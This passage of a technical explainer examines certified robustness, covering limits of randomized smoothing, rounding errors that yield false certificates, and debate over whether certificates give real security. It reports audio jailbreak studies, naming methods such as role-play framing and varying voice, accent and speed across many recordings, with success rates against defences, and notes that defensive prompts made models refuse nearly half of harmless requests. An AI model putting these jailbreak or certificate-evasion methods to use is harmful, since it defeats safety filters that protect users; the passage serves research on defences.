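The proof considers a base model built to give one answer for noisy copies of the original picture and another for noisy copies of the altered one. If it could do this reliably, the guarantee would fail, so the noise must look almost the same after any permitted change. In one dimension, this means the noise must be spread over a distance comparable to the shift it has to hide.

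A change can move many values by exactly $r$, some up and others down. Blum and colleagues show that at least $d/2$ of these changes are at right angles to each other, each with a length of at least $r\sqrt{d/2}$. The noise has to be spread that widely in all these directions. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared spreads add up to a total proportional to $d^2$, or to $d$ per value.

For the 224-by-224 picture, with $r$ = 16/255 and $m$ = 0.5, the formula requires a standard deviation of at least 1.2, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Normal noise would need a standard deviation of 36 for the same guarantee. The gap is large because Blum and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants, so their theorem is better evidence of how the noise grows with dimension than of how much a particular picture needs. The theorem also excludes very little when the vote is almost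 unanimous, since at $m$ = 0.999 it requires a standard deviation of only 0.03.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give a sharper limit for a narrower class of noise. They assume that the noise is independent for each value and has the same symmetric distribution everywhere, with standard deviation σ. If the winner has a share $p_A$ of at least one half and the runner-up has $p_B$, then no proof from these shares can certify an ℓ∞ radius above

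$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

The counterexample is a model whose output depends only on the total brightness of the picture. The noise in the individual values mostly cancels, so the total varies by only about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who brightens every value by $r$ raises the total by $rd$, which matches this variation once $r$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. Real classifiers don't work like this, but the vote shares alone aren't enough to rule it out.

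This limit is only 1.75 times the radius from normal noise when the vote is 90% to 10%, and three times that radius when it is 99% to 1%. Some alternatives to normal noise are much worse. Uniform noise, which gives every value within a fixed range the same probability, can't certify an ℓ∞ radius above $2\sqrt{3}\,\sigma/d$, even with a unanimous vote. At σ = 0.5, that is 0.003 grey levels for the 224-by-224 picture.

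*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) proves the most general result. If the defender uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise, no noise distribution can give useful certified accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. This holds even for schemes that choose different noise for each input.

The obstacle affects norms above ℓ2. For ℓ1, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, Yang and colleagues found that the choice of noise matters considerably. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified 25% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 4, compared with 14% for the previous best method, based on Laplace noise. Extra training to keep the network's answers stable under noise raised the figure to 39%.

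A larger picture can tolerate proportionally more noise, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out, so enlarging a picture doesn't by itself weaken the guarantee measured in grey levels. But the defender can't increase the noise if the model has to read small print in the larger picture.

### Information that votes leave out

All three results concern proofs that must hold for every model with the observed votes, so a defender who learns more about the model may be able to prove more. For example, the earlier one-dimensional model that answers "no" only near 0 had a certified radius of just 0.1 at 0, because a model with a single boundary at that distance would get the same share of "yes" votes at σ = 1.

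A second vote with less noise separates the two models. At σ = 0.25, the single-boundary model would answer "yes" on 66% of copies, and the real one does on 1.4%. The slope of the vote share also separates them. It is about 0.4 per unit of distance for the single-boundary model and zero for the real model, because the real model is symmetrical around 0. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) studies ways around these limits and builds on earlier second-order and higher-order certificates.

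Another option is to discard part of the input before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a lower-dimensional space, chosen to remove features that carry little information but leave the model vulnerable. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower dimensions and proves an ℓ2 radius for the original input.

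Suppose the system averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels before adding noise. A change of at most $r$ in each original value changes each average by at most $r$, and the smaller picture has only 9,408 values, so a radius of 1.6 now covers a change of 4.2 grey levels per value instead of one. To cover 16 grey levels with the same noise, the system would have to shrink the picture to about 14 by 14 pixels. At that size, a model might still tell a beach from a forest, but it couldn't read a sign.

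Bound propagation avoids these limits because it uses the network's weights and can work with ℓ∞ changes directly, but it doesn't yet scale to full-size language models.

### A different voice is a different recording

People can jailbreak audio models without calculating a subtle signal. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They converted the requests to speech with a text-to-speech program, played only the audio to each model, and used a language model to judge the replies.

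Some attacks reworded the request. Others kept the wording and tried 20 versions of the recording, and these attacks counted as successful if any version worked. The acoustic search varied the language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate. The signal search varied the tempo, pitch, noise, reverberation, compression and silence. The table gives average success rates with no defence, with an audio filter called VoiceShield, and with a system prompt that tells the model to be careful.

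| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request read aloud | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Explicit jailbreak instructions | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request hidden among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Request framed as a story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Signal search, 20 versions | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Acoustic search, 20 versions | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
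| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The jump from 7.1% to 45.8% overstates the effect of the voice, because the plain request was tried once and the search had 20 tries. Repeating the plain recording 20 times would be a fairer comparison, but the table doesn't include one. The signal search, which also had 20 tries, is a partial check. It succeeded half as often, so changes of voice and language do seem to matter. The tests used synthetic speech and no commercial systems, so the percentages may not carry over to real voice assistants.

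The defensive prompt stopped most attacks but also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. VoiceShield blocked nearly all the explicit jailbreak instructions but hardly affected the acoustic search. Certifying VoiceShield with randomized smoothing would probably not help against the search, because the 20 versions are too far apart for one certificate to cover two of them.

*Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker combine seven kinds of edit, including changes of pitch and speed. It limits the attack by meaning instead of distance, so an edit counts only if a transcript of the result still contains the same request. The next table gives the ℓ2 size of some changes of this sort, assuming a three-second clip with peaks at ±1 and an RMS level one-eighth of the peak. The last column compares each change with a certificate at 66 dB, about the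 strongest median that Park and colleagues reported.

| Change | SNR | Length compared with the certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing a tenth of a second | 15 dB | 360 times |
| Adding a 15 Hz tone with a height of 0.1, too low to hear | 5 dB | 1,100 times |
| Playing the clip 1% faster | −3 dB | 2,800 times |
| The same words from another speaker | −3 dB | 2,800 times |

A listener hears the same request after a 1% change in speed, but the ℓ2 distance is large because it compares the two recordings sample by sample. A 200 Hz tone becomes 202 Hz, so the two tones drift in and out of step twice a second. When they are fully out of step, their difference has twice the amplitude of the original tone, and averaged over the clip it has twice the energy. Speeding up a three-second clip also shortens it by 30 milliseconds, so the distance is undefined until someone pads it. Changing the speaker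 also preserves the request for a listener, but gives about the same distance because two people saying the same sentence produce almost unrelated waveforms.

A certificate can treat a change in speed as a single number instead of thousands of separate sample changes, as Fischer and colleagues did for volume. Nobody has a comparable number for "the same request in another voice". Rewording is even harder to certify, because a role-play version of a request shares few words with the original and the text certificates in the previous section cover at most a handful of changed tokens.

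A small ball makes sense for an attacker who has to hide a change in someone else's recording, but makes little sense for a user who records the whole request, since there is no original to stay close to.

### Rounding errors

The smoothing theorem assumes that the noise can take any value, but computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. Suppose a noise generator returns only multiples of 0.001. Every noisy copy of a pixel at 0.5 is then a multiple of 0.001, and no noisy copy of a pixel at 0.5004 is. A base model that answers "yes" to multiples of 0.001 and "no" to everything else will answer "yes" on all 10,000 noisy copies of the pixel at 0.5. The usual procedure then certifies a radius of 3.20σ, although the answer flips at a distance of 0.0004.

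Standard 32-bit numbers have much finer steps, about 0.00000006 between 0.5 and 1, but they can leave the same kind of trace. Voráček and Hein showed in 2023 that ordinary randomized smoothing can issue false certificates because of limited precision. An ordinary network is unlikely to pick up such traces by accident, so most published radii are probably close to correct. The risk is greater when the model's supplier benefits from a false certificate, because the supplier could train the model to exploit the traces. For inputs that are already whole numbers, such as 8-bit pixels, a defender can add whole-number noise and calculate the resulting guarantee exactly.

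Deterministic proofs have a similar weakness. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0 instead of 1. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which can differ between the verifier and the graphics card that runs the model. Jin and co-authors showed that an attacker can search for rounding errors that break certified guarantees. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, with enough slack to cover the deployed system's rounding errors.

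### One run instead of a vote

A smoothed model's certificate applies only if the deployed system takes a vote over noisy copies of each input. If each answer uses 100 copies, it takes about 100 times as much computation as a single run, so a company might be tempted to publish the certificate but run the base model once per request. There appears to be no public record of which services, if any, do this.

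The certificate gives only a weak guarantee for a single run on a noisy copy of the input, and none for a single run on the clean input. If 1% of noisy copies of the original get a wrong answer, a change of size σ can raise that share to 9%. An attacker who submits the altered input ten times could then have as much as a 62% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, which may be enough to defeat a safety filter.

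A certificate also applies to only one version of the model. If the company retrains the network or changes the system prompt, it has to compute the certificate again.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

In their ICML 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a defender can act on, because wrong answers and altered inputs can be certified too.

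They also worry about how people will interpret the word "guarantee". A manager who hears that a model is certifiably robust may decide that it needs no other protection, even though the certificate doesn't cover rotated pictures, tampered training data or stolen models. Certificates can also help attackers, who can use a published radius to decide how far from an input to start searching for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted people to see the radius.

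In their paper, they consider the reply that some protection is better than none, and answer that false confidence could outweigh the gain. Certified accuracy supports a stronger reply. Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.5, and the pictures it receives resemble the test pictures before any attacker changes them. Then no attacker limited to changes below 0.5 can push its accuracy below about 71%, whatever method they use, and this holds even if nobody knows which pictures were attacked. Testing a defence only against known attacks can't guarantee such a minimum, because a new attack may be more effective.

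This reply also weakens the point about helping attackers. Knowing the radius may save attackers some work outside the ball, but it can't help them find a successful attack inside it. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the radius anyway.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate is useful against an attacker whose changes stay within a known limit. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can know that limit. When an attacker hides a change in someone else's picture or recording, a defender can argue for a limit because someone might notice a large change. In a jailbreak, the attacker chooses the request, the voice and the picture, so the defender can't make that argument. The position paper is right about jailbreaks, and the audio results above support it.

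### What to ask of a certificate

Cullen and colleagues want papers to report computing time, memory and how much of the work can run in parallel. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, already compares bound-based verifiers on shared terms, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. Cullen and colleagues also want papers to put each radius in context, because a radius of 2 is large if ordinary inputs from different classes lie 2 apart but small if they lie 50 apart. The table adds the figures that mattered most for the certificates in earlier sections.

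| Figure to ask for | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| The exact system in the proof, including any resizing, clipping or rescaling | Whether the company runs the same system |
| The radius in grey levels, decibels or tokens, with the size of the input | How it compares with real attacks |
| Certified accuracy at several fixed radii, and the accuracy of the original model | How much accuracy the guarantee costs |
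| The noise level, the number of copies and the largest radius they allow | Whether the radius reflects the model or only the sample size |
| The failure probability of all the confidence limits together | Whether the stated confidence is real |
| The decision threshold, and the share of harmless inputs that the system flags or refuses | Whether a large radius comes from flagging almost everything |
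| The share of inputs on which the system abstains | How often users get no answer |
| The smallest successful attack on the same certified model | How loose the proof may be |
| The typical distance between ordinary inputs with different answers | Whether the radius is large for this kind of data |
| The number of test inputs and how the researchers chose them | Whether the results apply to other inputs |
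| The number format and the treatment of rounding | Whether the proof holds on a real computer |
| The time per certificate, and the number of copies behind each live answer | Whether users get the certified model at all |
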